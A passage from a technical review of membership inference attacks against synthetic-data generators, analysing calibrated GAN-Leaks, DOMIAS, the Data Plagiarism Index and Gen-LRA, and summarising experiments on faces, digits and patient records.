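The last step can introduce a large error. Suppose two generators θ′ are equally likely, and their closest outputs to record B are at distances 1 and 4. The average is 2.5, the reference distance in the table, but c(B) is 1.64. If B is at distance 1.0 from the victim's output, the exact probability of membership is 66%. Using the average instead of c(B) gives 82%. An attacker who trained only one reference generator would get either 50% or 95%, depending on which of the two it was.

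### How well the assumptions hold

Real records are often not independent. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) trained generators on 21,057 intensive-care stays from 16,320 patients, so some patients contributed more than one stay. Two stays by the same patient are likely to resemble each other. If the victim model copied one of them, its output would also be close to the other, even if the other was not in the training data.

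The ideal calibration in step 3 could handle this, because its generators θ′ train on all the other members' records, including the patient's first stay. They would copy that stay too, so the subtraction would cancel the effect. But an attacker does not have those records. Chen and colleagues trained their reference generator on a separate dataset, so it would not copy the first stay, and the attacker would wrongly label the second stay as a member. This error might not matter to an insurer, since the patient really was in the data. Zhumagambetov and colleagues avoided the problem in their evaluation by putting all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split.

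The uniform prior over parameters is unrealistic, since the architecture and training method make some parameters far more likely than others, but the proof barely depends on it. Any other prior would multiply both probabilities in step 1 by the same factor at θ_v, and that factor would cancel. The prior would affect only the weights of the generators θ′ in the average, and the attacker could allow for that by using the victim's architecture and training method for the reference generator. GAN-Leaks used the victim's architecture in its white-box attacks. In the black-box settings, it assumed that the attacker did not know the architecture and used an unrelated one.

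The assumed loss is harder to defend for GANs, because their training does not minimise the distance from each member to the generator's closest output. The generator may produce nothing close to some members. The assumption suits a variational autoencoder (VAE) better, because a VAE is trained partly to reconstruct each training record.

A sharply peaked posterior means that generators trained on the same data end up nearly the same. Neural networks generally do not, because their random starting values and the order of the training records affect the result. Chen and colleagues left two types of GAN out of their tests on small training sets because training was unstable.

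This assumption also conflicts with the purpose of the attack, because step 6 is most accurate when calibration is least useful. Suppose that l(x, θ′) varies between training runs according to a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Under the posterior in step 2, adding x to the training data lowers the average distance by s² and leaves the spread unchanged. If s is close to zero, one reference generator is a close substitute for the average, but the victim's distance is almost the same for members and non-members. When s is larger, the attacker does better with several reference generators. If s = 1 for every record, an attacker who knew the average distance for each record would reach an AUC of 0.76, while one with a single reference generator would reach 0.69. Averaging the distances for ten reference generators would raise the AUC to 0.75.

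### What "near-optimal" means

An ideal attacker, who knows the exact probability of membership, makes no more errors on average than any other attacker with the same information. GAN-Leaks calls its calibrated attack near-optimal because σ(−L_cal) approximates this probability, but it does not say how close the approximation is. Step 5 bounds c(x), but nothing limits how far one reference generator's distance may be from c(x).

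Even an optimal attack would do no better than guessing against a generator that had not overfitted. The theorem also does not guarantee that the calibrated attack beats other practical attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the black-box attack by Hayes and colleagues did slightly better against two of the five face generators.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's parameters. A full black-box attacker has only k synthetic records, and the distance to the nearest one matches the negative log of the Parzen window estimate to within log k. If the attacker also draws k records from the reference generator, the difference between the two distances can be wrong by up to log k in either direction. For 20,000 records, this error can reach 9.9, enough to turn a membership probability of 50% into 99.995%.

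σ(−L_cal) depends on the units of L, as exp(−L_min) does. If every distance were ten times larger, B's supposed probability of membership would rise from 82% to 99.99997%.

σ(−L_cal) applies only when half the candidates are members. If one in ten is a member, B's probability falls from 82% to 33%. Chen and colleagues measured success by AUC, so their experiments do not show whether 82% of candidates with a calculated probability of 82% are members.

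### Two attacks called "GAN-Leaks calibrated"

The original attack measures both distances to the output of a generator. For black-box attacks on face generators, Chen and colleagues trained one reference model on Labeled Faces in the Wild and used it for every victim model. For patient records, they tested two types of GAN and used each as the reference for the other.

Some later benchmarks use the same name for a simpler procedure, which measures the distance from the query record to the closest real record in the reference set:

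L_cal(x) = (distance to nearest synthetic record) − (distance to nearest reference record)

van Breugel and colleagues describe the original method correctly, with its reference generator. They then interpret it as an extreme case of their own attack, DOMIAS, which divides one density estimate by another. In that interpretation the attacker takes k records directly from the reference set and k from the synthetic set.

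The public DOMIAS software appears to use the direct version. According to PyPI's *DOMIAS* page, a user supplies the generator to be tested and the size of the reference set, and the results include an attack called "gan_leaks_cal". There is no setting for a reference generator. The software could train one internally, but the documentation does not mention this.

The evidence is clearer for *Synth-MIA*, where Ward and colleagues call the attack DCR-Diff and define it by the distance to the nearest reference record. It took 0.15 seconds on average, compared with 0.14 for the uncalibrated attack, and the extra 0.01 seconds is far too short to train a generator.

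Their printed formula has a sign error, however. It gives the score as

−(distance to nearest synthetic record) − (distance to nearest reference record)

Under this formula A would score −0.4 and B −3.5, so A would rank first by a wider margin than under the raw score. The second sign should be a plus. The software probably uses the correct sign, because DCR-Diff had a better average rank than the uncalibrated attack in the benchmark.

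Results from these two packages are therefore weak evidence of how well the original attack works, since the two procedures can give different answers. A generator often has systematic faults, such as blurring fine detail in images or missing unusual combinations of diagnoses. A reference generator may well have the same faults, and if so, subtracting its distance removes their effect. Real reference records have no such faults, so the direct version leaves the effect in the score. If the faults are worse for complex records, the direct version will underestimate how likely those records are to be members.

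However, a reference generator can introduce its own errors. If it produces nothing like a rare group of patients, everyone in that group will be far from its output, and the non-members among them will look like members. The direct version avoids this risk and requires no training, but the attacker must remove the query record from the reference set. An insurer that left an applicant's own file in the set would get a reference distance of zero and could never identify that applicant as a member.

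The theorem supports only the original version, because c(x) is an average over generators. The direct version has to rely on the density-ratio argument. Van Breugel and colleagues also criticise Chen and colleagues for not properly explaining why an attacker needs reference data and for not testing how much. The first criticism seems too harsh, given the theorem and the discussion of easy and hard records. The second is fair, and it matters more for the direct version, where the size of the reference set affects every score.

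### Unequal set sizes

The distance to the nearest of n records is roughly proportional to n^(−1/d), where d is the effective number of dimensions. A reference set smaller than the synthetic set therefore gives longer distances, even if both come from the same population. With d = 8, a reference set a tenth the size of the synthetic set gives distances about 10^(1/8) ≈ 1.33 times as long.

When the distances are subtracted, this bias grows with the reference distance. It adds 0.07 to the difference for a common record with a reference distance of 0.2, and 0.83 for a rare record at 2.5. The table below adds C, a rare non-member, and D, a common member, to the earlier example. It also shows the ratio of the two distances as an alternative to the difference. Lower values suggest membership in every column.

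| Record | Distances with equal sets | Difference, equal sets | Difference, small reference set | Ratio, equal sets | Ratio, small reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common non-member | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B, rare member | 1.0 and 2.5 | −1.5 | −2.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C, rare non-member | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 | −0.83 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| D, common member | 0.1 and 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

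With sets of equal size, both members rank ahead of both non-members. With the smaller reference set, the difference ranks non-member C ahead of member D, and the AUC falls from 1 to 0.75. The attacker would wrongly label C a member only because it is unusual. The ratio changes by the same factor for every record, so its ranking stays the same.

The bias is larger still with the squared distances that Chen and colleagues use, because squaring the distances also squares the factor. In this example, squared reference distances would be 78% larger.

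Such imbalances occur in practice. In the *Synth-MIA* benchmark, Ward and colleagues train on 80% of each dataset, generate a synthetic set of the same size, and use half of the remaining 20% as reference data. The reference set is eight times smaller than the synthetic set, which makes reference distances about 30% longer when d = 8. The sample code on the PyPI page has the opposite imbalance, with 1,000 reference records and 100 synthetic ones. For the same d, reference distances would be about 25% too short, making rare members harder to find. The page's command for reproducing the main experiments uses 10,000 of each.

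An attacker who trains a reference generator can avoid the problem by drawing as many records from it as the publisher released. Chen and colleagues may not have done this. They write that they search the reference generator as they would a white-box victim, adjusting the latent code to bring the output as close as possible to the query record. If they also did so in their full black-box attacks, they compared the closest of 20,000 random outputs from the victim with the closest output they could find from the reference generator. This would have the same effect as using a reference set much larger than the synthetic set.

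In the direct version, the simplest way to correct for unequal set sizes is to discard records at random from the larger set until the sizes match. But if the synthetic set is eight times the size of the reference set and contains a single near-copy of the query record, the attacker has only a one-in-eight chance of keeping that copy. Multiplying each reference distance by (n_ref/n_syn)^(1/d), where n_ref and n_syn are the sizes of the two sets, keeps all the records but requires an estimate of d.

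A ratio needs neither remedy if d is the same for every record, but in real tables d may vary. Healthy patients might differ from one another in only a few columns and severely ill patients in many. If d were 4 for healthy patients and 16 for severely ill ones, a reference set ten times smaller would make their reference distances 78% and 15% longer, respectively, so the ratio would be biased towards labelling healthy patients as members. A ratio is also undefined when the reference distance is zero, which will often happen in sparse yes-or-no data with many identical records.

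Scores that count neighbours instead of measuring distances also need synthetic and reference sets of equal size. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2024), in *Data Plagiarism Index*, find the records closest to the query record in the combined synthetic and reference sets, then divide the number of synthetic neighbours by the number of reference neighbours. They treat a value of 1 as a sign of no copying, which makes sense only if the sets are the same size. If the synthetic set were eight times larger and the generator copied nothing, the typical value would be about 8. With ten neighbours, 31% of records would have no reference neighbour, so their index would be infinite.

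Unequal set sizes can even make an audit report leakage when the generator has copied nothing. Octopize's vendor page *Can an attacker tell if your data was used?* describes an audit that divides each real record's nearest-synthetic distance by its distance to the nearest real record "in the opposite subset". If that means comparing members with non-members and vice versa, the two groups must be the same size. With 80% members and 20% non-members, each member has a quarter as many real records to match against as each non-member. When d = 8, this makes members' reference distances 19% longer and their ratios 16% lower, and the audit would report the lower ratios as leakage.

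## Theory: density ratios and local likelihoods

van Breugel and colleagues calibrate with densities instead of distances. They argue that an attacker who has only synthetic data cannot tell copying from a real feature of the population. DOMIAS, their attack, therefore divides the density of synthetic records at the query record by the density of real records there.

### The objection to density alone

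The full black-box attacks that use no reference data all assume a score of the form f(p_G(x)), where p_G is the synthetic density and f is increasing. Van Breugel and colleagues test this assumption on a one-variable example whose synthetic density has a small bump at x = 4. The generator may have put the bump there by copying a training record, or many real people may have values near 4. The synthetic density is the same in both cases, so no function of it can distinguish them.

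The bump also changes rank when the variable is rescaled. On the original scale, the bump near x = 4 is too low for the attacker to infer membership, but after taking logarithms, the attacker would infer it for the same points. Density is probability per unit of length, and taking logarithms changes lengths unevenly. An interval of width 0.1 shrinks to about 0.025 around x = 4 and grows to about 0.2 around x = 0.5. The probability in each interval stays the same, so the density rises fourfold at 4 and halves at 0.5.

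The densities below are invented to show the effect.

| Query record | Synthetic density, original scale | Synthetic density, log scale | Real density, original scale | Real density, log scale | Density ratio, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| x = 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.5 |

Synthetic density alone ranks x = 0.5 first on the original scale and x = 4 first on the log scale. Ranking by distance to the nearest synthetic record also depends on the scale. If the closest synthetic values are 0.6 and 4.3, the record at 0.5 is nearer to its match on the original scale (0.1 against 0.3), but the record at 4 is nearer on the log scale (0.07 against 0.18). Purely categorical tables have probabilities instead of densities, and relabelling the categories leaves those unchanged, but the attacker still cannot tell whether a peak in the synthetic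 data also exists in the population.

van Breugel and colleagues add that density-only attacks cannot find members in sparse regions, where the records of minority groups often lie. This holds for a smooth density estimate. It is too strong for the nearest-synthetic distance, which is zero for an exact copy however rare the record.

### The DOMIAS score

The DOMIAS score is the density ratio

A(x) = p_G(x) / p_R(x)

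where p_R is the density of real records in the population. A ratio of 2.5 means that the generator produces records like x two and a half times as often as they occur in reality. A density-only score amounts to assuming that p_R is the same everywhere. That assumption itself depends on the scale, because a variable that is uniform in x is not uniform in log x.

To prove that the ratio does not depend on the scale, let y = g(x) be an invertible transformation, and let |J(x)| be the factor by which it stretches a small volume around x.

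1. The transformation moves the probability near x to y without changing its amount, so both densities fall by the same factor:

   p̃_G(y) = p_G(x) / |J(x)| and p̃_R(y) = p_R(x) / |J(x)|

2. Dividing one by the other cancels |J(x)|, which leaves p_G(x) / p_R(x).

Subtracting the densities would not solve the problem, because the difference p_G(x) − p_R(x) would keep the factor 1/|J(x)|. The theorem requires the real density to be positive wherever the synthetic density is. Generators can break this condition by producing impossible records, such as a pregnant man. The ratio is still defined for query records, because they are real.

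Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) prove the same result in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* and use it to improve estimates. They transform both datasets so that the two densities lie closer together, then estimate the ratio in the new space. This helps only because the estimated ratio, unlike the true one, depends on the representation. For example, a Gaussian kernel of fixed width covers different records on a log scale than on the original scale, so an attacker using DOMIAS still has to choose a sensible scale.

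The attack has five steps:

1. Fit a density estimate p̂_R to the reference set.
2. Fit a density estimate p̂_G to the synthetic set.
3. Compute p̂_G(x) / p̂_R(x) for every query record.
4. Choose a threshold, such as the median of these scores.
5. Label the records above the threshold as members.

The median is the right threshold only if about half of the query records are members. Van Breugel and colleagues leave open how an attacker who does not know the share of members should choose a threshold.

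### Calibrated GAN-Leaks as a limiting case

Suppose the attacker estimates both densities with Gaussian kernels of the same width h. Write r_S for the distance from the query record to the nearest synthetic record and r_R for its distance to the nearest reference record. As in the earlier bound on the Parzen window estimate, the nearest record determines the logarithm of each estimate to within the logarithm of the set's size. Subtracting the two gives

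(r_R² − r_S²)/(2h²) − log n_syn ≤ log(p̂_G(x)/p̂_R(x)) ≤ (r_R² − r_S²)/(2h²) + log n_ref

As h shrinks, the distance term grows without limit while log n_syn and log n_ref stay fixed. For example, if r_S = 1, r_R = 2 and each set has 10,000 records, the distance term at h = 1 is 1.5 and the bounds are −7.7 and 10.7. At h = 0.1 the term is 150, and the other records can change it by at most 9.2.

For very narrow kernels, DOMIAS therefore ranks records by r_R² − r_S². This is the calibrated score if L is the squared distance, as in Chen and colleagues' formula, and the attacker measures the reference distance to real records. The original attack measures that distance to a reference generator's output, so the denominator of the density ratio estimates that generator's density instead of p_R.

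The limit does not justify subtracting plain distances, because squaring the distances first can change how records are ranked. A record with distances of 0.1 and 0.5 has a larger difference (0.4) than one with distances of 1.8 and 2.0 (0.2), but a smaller difference of squares (0.24 compared with 0.76).

### Wider kernels, flows and classifiers

A score that uses only the nearest reference record depends heavily on chance. A non-member whose closest reference record happens to be far away will look like a member. With a wider kernel, dozens of reference records contribute to the estimate, so one gap matters less. But a wider kernel also smooths away the peak that a near-copy leaves in the synthetic density.

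van Breugel and colleagues set the width by Scott's rule, which makes it proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)) for n records and d columns. The rule also partly corrects for unequal sets. With d = 8, a reference set an eighth the size of the synthetic set has distances about 30% longer, but its kernels are 19% wider.

Their main experiments used a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns the data into a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps. If f is the whole transformation and t is the simple density, usually a standard Gaussian, then, as Choi and colleagues explain,

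p(x) = t(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant is the stretching factor from the invariance proof. The formula gives the fitted model's density exactly, though the model may fit the data badly. A flow can follow curved relationships between columns, whereas a Gaussian kernel has the same shape everywhere. Van Breugel and colleagues found that the flow did better than kernels with plenty of data and worse with little data.

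An attacker can also estimate the ratio without estimating either density. Train a classifier on equal numbers of synthetic and reference records, and let c(x) be its estimated probability that x is synthetic. For an ideal classifier, Bayes' theorem gives

p_G(x)/p_R(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Hayes and colleagues had already used such a classifier as an attack. Van Breugel and colleagues list it as a heuristic that approximates neither kind of score, but an ideal version would rank records exactly as DOMIAS does.

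### Errors in the denominator

Suppose a non-member lies where the true synthetic and real densities are both 0.001, so the true ratio of synthetic to real density is 1. If the attacker underestimates the synthetic density by 0.0009, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the record looks less like a member. The same error in the real density raises the ratio to 10 and may put the record at the top of the attacker's ranking. A few such errors can sharply reduce the TPR at low FPR while barely changing the AUC. These errors are most likely for rare records, which have few reference records nearby.

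*A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (Volker, de Wolf and van Kesteren, 2024) recommends estimating the ratio directly, because density estimation is hard, especially with many columns, and dividing one estimate by another tends to magnify the errors. It cites simulations in which direct methods usually beat a ratio of two kernel estimates. However, those simulations covered tasks such as outlier detection, and a smooth model of the ratio could miss a peak around a single copied record.

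Another remedy is to bound the score. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) divides by an equal mixture of the two densities instead of by one of them. If A is the ordinary ratio, the relative ratio is 2A/(1 + A), which never exceeds 2. The bound stabilises averages over many records, but it does not help an attacker who calculates the relative ratio from the same two density estimates, because the relative ratio increases with A and so ranks records in the same order.

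Two attacks published after DOMIAS keep the comparison with reference data but make it more local.

### The Data Plagiarism Index

Ward and colleagues found that DOMIAS did no better than guessing on census records with 109 columns after encoding, because its density estimates failed to converge. Their Data Plagiarism Index replaces the estimates with counts, taking the ratio of synthetic to reference records among the query record's K nearest neighbours. With K = 10, eight synthetic and two reference records give an index of 4, which they regard as serious copying. Five of each give 1. Two synthetic and eight reference records give 0.25, which may indicate underfitting.

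This is also a density ratio. If the ball that holds the K neighbours has volume V, and k_S of them are synthetic and k_R are reference records, the two density estimates are k_S/(n_syn·V) and k_R/(n_ref·V). Dividing them cancels V:

p̂_G(x)/p̂_R(x) = (k_S/k_R) · (n_ref/n_syn)

When the sets are the same size, this equals the index. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) interprets neighbour counts in the same way. The ball is larger in sparser regions, so the attacker only has to choose K, not a bandwidth.

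But a single count ratio is noisy. *Direct Estimation of Information Divergence Using Nearest Neighbor Ratios* (Noshad, Moon and colleagues, 2017) measures how far two distributions differ by averaging such ratios over a whole dataset, which cancels much of the noise, but an attacker has only one ratio per query record. If the generator copies nothing and the synthetic and reference sets are equal in size, each neighbour is synthetic with a probability of about one half. At K = 10, 5.5% of records would then have an index of 4 or more by chance. One in 1,024 would have only synthetic neighbours, the highest possible score, so an attacker who wants an FPR well below 0.1% needs a larger K. At K = 20, the value Ward and colleagues used for their main results, only 0.6% of records would have an index of 4 or more by chance.

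They present the index as a measure of data-copying in the spirit of *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020). That paper distinguishes copying, where synthetic records lie closer to the training records than new real records would, from over-representation, where the generator produces too many records in some region. Its two examples show that the index mainly measures over-representation.

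- Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups and the generator models one of them perfectly but ignores the other. It has copied nobody. Yet the index is about 2 for everyone in the first group, whether or not they are members, and so is the DOMIAS score.
- Suppose the generator simply outputs training records drawn at random with replacement. If it draws as many as there are members, 63% of members have a nearest-synthetic distance of zero. With K = 20, the index barely reacts. A member has on average one exact copy among the 20 neighbours, and the other 19 divide evenly, so the expected split is 10.5 to 9.5.

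Over-representation becomes more like copying as the neighbourhood shrinks. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) defines copying as a concentration of synthetic records near a training record that exceeds the true concentration by a chosen factor λ > 1. This definition uses a density ratio in a region that may be much smaller than the ball containing 20 neighbours.

The index detects something different from calibrated GAN-Leaks, which compares distances to the nearest records. Ward and colleagues computed both scores for eight types of generator and found correlations from 0.27 to 0.52. The correlations may be low partly because one score is a ratio and the other a difference, and the correlation they used measures only linear agreement.

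### Gen-LRA

Attackers who know the generator's design can retrain it many times with and without the query record and see which versions produce data like the published set. This takes a lot of computation, and a publisher can prevent it by keeping the design secret. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2025) proposes the Generative Likelihood Ratio Attack (Gen-LRA), which refits a kernel density estimate instead of retraining the generator.

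1. Fit a Gaussian KDE to the reference set R of m records.
2. For each query record x, fit a second KDE to R with x added.
3. Find the k synthetic records nearest to x. The default is k = 10.
4. For each of these synthetic records s, subtract the log-density under the first KDE from the log-density under the second.
5. Add up the k differences to get the score.

A high score means adding x makes the nearby synthetic records more likely, as one would expect if the generator had trained on x. The bandwidth comes from Silverman's rule, a standard formula based on the number of records and columns.

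The attacker does not actually have to fit the KDE again. If K_h is the kernel, the second estimate is

p̂_{R∪{x}}(s) = [m·p̂_R(s) + K_h(s − x)] / (m + 1)

Write w(s) for the kernel weight that x contributes at s, divided by the total weight of all m reference records there. Each difference in step 4 is then exactly

log(1 + w(s)) − log(1 + 1/m)

If x contributes as much at s as the whole reference set, w(s) = 1 and the first term is 0.69. The difference is positive whenever x contributes more than the average reference record.

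Ward and colleagues suggest zero as a natural threshold because they take a positive score to imply some overfitting to x, but the attack needs a higher one. The attacker has chosen the synthetic records because they are close to x, so x will usually be closer to them than the average reference record is, and most non-members would probably score above zero too. The choice of threshold does not affect the attack's ranking of records or its AUC.

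### Gen-LRA's theorems

Ward and colleagues first prove that the score, when computed from the true distributions, is invariant under any invertible and continuously differentiable transformation whose Jacobian is never zero. As with DOMIAS, the result does not extend to kernel estimates. When they encoded the same tables in three ways, the mean AUC of the 100 best runs was 0.62 with numbered categories, 0.59 with a neural encoder and 0.58 with principal components.

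The closed-form theorem approximates the score for a Gaussian KDE:

score ≈ (1/(m + 1)) · sum over the k neighbours s of [K_h(s − x)/p̂_R(s) − 1]

The proof assumes that p̂_R(s) is at least some positive constant at every neighbour, and that k is fixed or grows more slowly than m. It replaces each difference, which has the form log(1 + u), with u, an accurate approximation when u is small. In the formula, a synthetic record counts most when it is close to x and far from the reference records. DOMIAS evaluates its ratio once, at x, whereas Gen-LRA adds up a similar ratio at k nearby synthetic records.

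The approximation can fail badly for a near-copy, because u is then large. In 40 independent columns with 500 reference records, Silverman's rule gives h ≈ 0.82, and the reference record nearest to s is typically at a squared distance of about 40. If s almost coincides with x, the exact difference is about 30, but the approximation gives many billions. The reference set would have to be enormous for the approximation to be accurate for such a record. The exact score then behaves like a distance comparison, since log(1 + w(s)) is close to (squared distance from s to its nearest reference record − squared distance from s to x)/(2h²). This resembles calibrated GAN-Leaks, but with distances measured from the synthetic record instead of the query record.

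The third theorem concerns power and assumes a model of local overfitting, in which the generator's density is

p_G(s) = p(s) + (ε/n) · [φ_ρ(s; x₁) + … + φ_ρ(s; x_n)] + u(s)

Here p is the population density and x₁, …, x_n are the members. Each φ_ρ is a bump of total probability 1, concentrated within distance ρ of its member. The overfitting strength ε lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy. The remainder u(s) removes the same amount of probability from elsewhere. Under this model and the conditions of the closed-form theorem, the mean score of members exceeds that of non-members by at least approximately

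(kε/((m + 1)n)) · Ψ, with Ψ = ∫ K_h(s − x)·φ_ρ(s; x)/p̂_R(s) ds

The argument is that, on average, members differ from non-members only in having a bump centred on their own records. Ψ is large when the kernel overlaps the bump, so the bandwidth should roughly match ρ.

A gap between means does not guarantee a high AUC or any particular TPR, since a few members with very large scores could produce the gap. The proof, which Ward and colleagues call a sketch, uses the closed-form approximation and treats the k nearest synthetic records as random draws from the generator. The factor k comes from treating them this way, so the theorem is not good evidence that more neighbours make a stronger attack.

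Ward and colleagues also appeal to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which a likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test at any FPR. The lemma applies to the true likelihood of the synthetic data with and without x in the training set. Gen-LRA uses a KDE of reference records in place of the generator, so the lemma does not guarantee that its test is the most powerful. Their claim that DOMIAS tests "the wrong membership hypothesis" is also mistaken, because under their own model the synthetic density has an extra bump at each member's record, which raises the DOMIAS ratio there.

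### The simulation study

To test these predictions, Ward and colleagues built a generator with a known amount of overfitting. The population had 40 independent columns, each normally distributed with variance 1. They drew 500 members, 500 non-members and 500 reference records, then created 500 synthetic records. Each was a fresh draw from the population with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it was a random member's record with Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ added to every column. They varied ε from 0 to 1 and ρ from 0.1 to 1.7, with ten random seeds for each combination, and compared Gen-LRA at k = 1 and k = 10 with DOMIAS and the distance to the nearest synthetic record.

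With ε = 0.5 there were three patterns:

- **Near-exact copies (ρ below about 0.7).** The nearest-synthetic distance, DOMIAS and Gen-LRA with k = 1 all reached an AUC of about 0.69 and found about 40% of members with no false accusations. Gen-LRA with k = 10 found fewer, because nine unrelated neighbours added noise.
- **Approximate copies (ρ from 0.7 to 1.5).** Gen-LRA with k = 10 did best. DOMIAS and the nearest-synthetic distance fell towards guessing, and Gen-LRA with k = 1 declined more slowly.
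- **Very noisy copies (ρ above 1.5).** Every attack was close to guessing.

The results for near-exact copies are about as good as any attack could achieve. The probability that a given member has no copy in the synthetic set is (1 − ε/500)^500 ≈ e^(−ε), so at ε = 0.5 the generator copied only 39% of members. An attacker who identified every copied member and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of 0.70. The plain distance needs no calibration when the copying is this exact.

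At ρ = 1, AUC and TPR rose roughly in line with ε for all the attacks, as the theorem predicts for the mean gap. At ε = 1, Gen-LRA with k = 10 reached an AUC of about 0.81, close to the ceiling of 0.82. It identified about 40% of members without flagging any non-members, roughly twice as many as the nearest-synthetic distance and four times as many as DOMIAS.

In Ward and colleagues' set-up, searching ten neighbours probably works better than searching one because a member's synthetic copy is often not the nearest synthetic record. At ρ = 1, the squared distance between the copy and the original averages 40, and the closest unrelated synthetic record is typically about as far away. A search for one neighbour therefore often picks the wrong record, whereas a search for ten usually includes the copy. Ward and colleagues say instead that several synthetic records near a member each carry part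 of the evidence, but this is unlikely because at ε = 0.5 only 9% of members have two or more copies.

The simulation may also overstate how well Gen-LRA performs. Noise with ρ = 1 doubles the variance of every column, so the noisy copies lie well outside the bulk of the real data, where reference records are scarce. That makes w(s) large for the member that the generator copied. A real generator's imperfect copies would probably look more like ordinary records, and the reference set would then help Gen-LRA less.

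Cutting the kernel bandwidth to a tenth of the default, Silverman's width, barely changed the results, but raising it to ten times the default reduced the attack to near guessing. Narrowing had little effect because the default is already close to the small-width limit. In 40 dimensions, the kernel is so narrow that the nearest records dominate, so narrowing it further rescales the scores without changing their order much.

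Ward and colleagues also replaced the KDE with normalizing flows on real tables, and the strongest attacks became weaker. Two flows trained on almost identical data still differ by chance, which can hide the effect of adding one record, whereas two KDEs with the same bandwidth differ only because of that record. However, the test used reference sets of only 250 records, too few to favour a flow. The result is not a reason to avoid flows in DOMIAS, which fits its two densities to different datasets and so does not depend on such a small change.

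## Controlled experiments on images, patient records and location traces

The researchers who designed the attacks ran the first experiments on real data. They trained the generators themselves, so they knew which records were members and could encourage overfitting by keeping the training set small. The attacks were often near-perfect when the generator was trained on a few hundred records, but close to random guessing when it was trained on 20,000.

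### LOGAN: attacks through a discriminator

Hayes and colleagues attacked image generators by scoring records with a discriminator. An attacker with full access used the target's own discriminator, while one without full access trained a new GAN on the synthetic images and used its discriminator. Later papers call both attacks LOGAN.

The data were 13,233 photographs of faces, the 60,000 small colour images of CIFAR-10, and 88,702 retina scans. For faces and CIFAR-10, the generator trained on a random 10% of the images. The number of images the attacker labelled "member" equalled the number of training images, and the table gives the share of those labels that were correct.

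| Attack | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Synthetic images only | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Synthetic images, plus 30% of members and non-members already known | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| The target's own discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |

A GAN's generator learns about the members only through the discriminator, which trains on them directly, so some of what the discriminator memorises may never reach the synthetic images. The attack on these images also needed a lot of them, and worked best after 50,000 training steps, which used 1.6 million images from the target.

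The retina results are weaker evidence of memorisation than they look. Hayes and colleagues trained the generator on scans showing moderate to severe disease, which made up 19.7% of the dataset. The 20% baseline suggests the non-members were the healthier scans. If so, an attacker could succeed by telling diseased retinas from healthier ones, even if the generator had memorised none of the scans.

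Hayes and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate synthetic images from known non-members, using 2,382 faces or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In theory, this kind of classifier estimates the DOMIAS density ratio, but theirs did no better than guessing at telling members from non-members. It probably learned to recognise flaws in the synthetic images, which did not help because members and non-members are both real images without those flaws.

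### The Monte Carlo attack on handwritten digits

Hilprecht and colleagues tested their Monte Carlo attack mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The generators were a VAE and DCGAN, which is a standard GAN for images. They trained each generator on only 6,000 of the 60,000 training images to provoke overfitting, and took non-members from the rest. Each attack used 100 members, 100 non-members and a million synthetic digits. They repeated the attack ten times for each of ten training subsets.

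The attack labelled 60% of single records correctly against the VAE. In the regulator's task of deciding which of two sets of 100 records came from the training data, it was right 99.75% of the time against the VAE and about 75% of the time against the GAN. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in every case. A Gaussian kernel density estimate did no better than guessing, and neither did LOGAN, even with access to the GAN's discriminator.

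The near-perfect result on sets follows from the modest result on single records. Under the median rule, the attack is equivalent to ranking records by distance to the nearest synthetic record, and it labels 100 of the 200 as members. At 60% accuracy, about 60 of those labels go to real members and 40 to non-members. Random labelling would give each group 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a normal approximation predicts that the attacker picks the right set 99.8% of the time. By the same calculation, 75% accuracy on sets against the GAN corresponds to only about 52% on single records.

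An attack that is right 60% of the time would be of little use to an insurer. If one applicant in ten were a member, only 14% of the applicants it flagged as members would be members.

Hilprecht and colleagues then trained the VAE with more data or with more dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting. They compared the Monte Carlo attack with a reconstruction attack, which requires access to the VAE itself. The reconstruction attack passes the query record through the VAE many times and treats a small average error as a sign of membership.

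| VAE's training | Monte Carlo, single records | Monte Carlo, sets | Reconstruction, single records | Reconstruction, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 images, 90% of neurons kept | 59.9% | 99.8% | 70.1% | 100% |
| 12,000 images, 90% kept | 57.1% | 94.8% | 62.2% | 100% |
| 24,000 images, 90% kept | 50.8% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 98.5% |
| 6,000 images, 70% kept | 53.2% | 78.5% | 58.3% | 97.0% |
| 6,000 images, 50% kept | 51.5% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 86.0% |

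Quadrupling the training set almost eliminated the signal in the synthetic digits, but the VAE still retained information about its members. A publisher benefits from that difference only by releasing the digits without the model. Dropout also protected members but made the digits blurrier.

Hilprecht and colleagues concluded that the choice of training subset makes no significant difference, because a test on four VAEs found no difference in mean accuracy (p ≈ 0.64). With only four models, this is weak evidence that the subsets are equally vulnerable.

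The Monte Carlo attack did slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the attack through the GAN's own discriminator. Hilprecht and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the synthetic images, since the attack relies on very close matches. Image quality is not the whole explanation, because the VAE was easier to attack than the GAN on Fashion-MNIST even though the GAN's images were more detailed.

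### GAN-Leaks: three kinds of data

Chen and colleagues extended the tests beyond images. Their data came from three sources:

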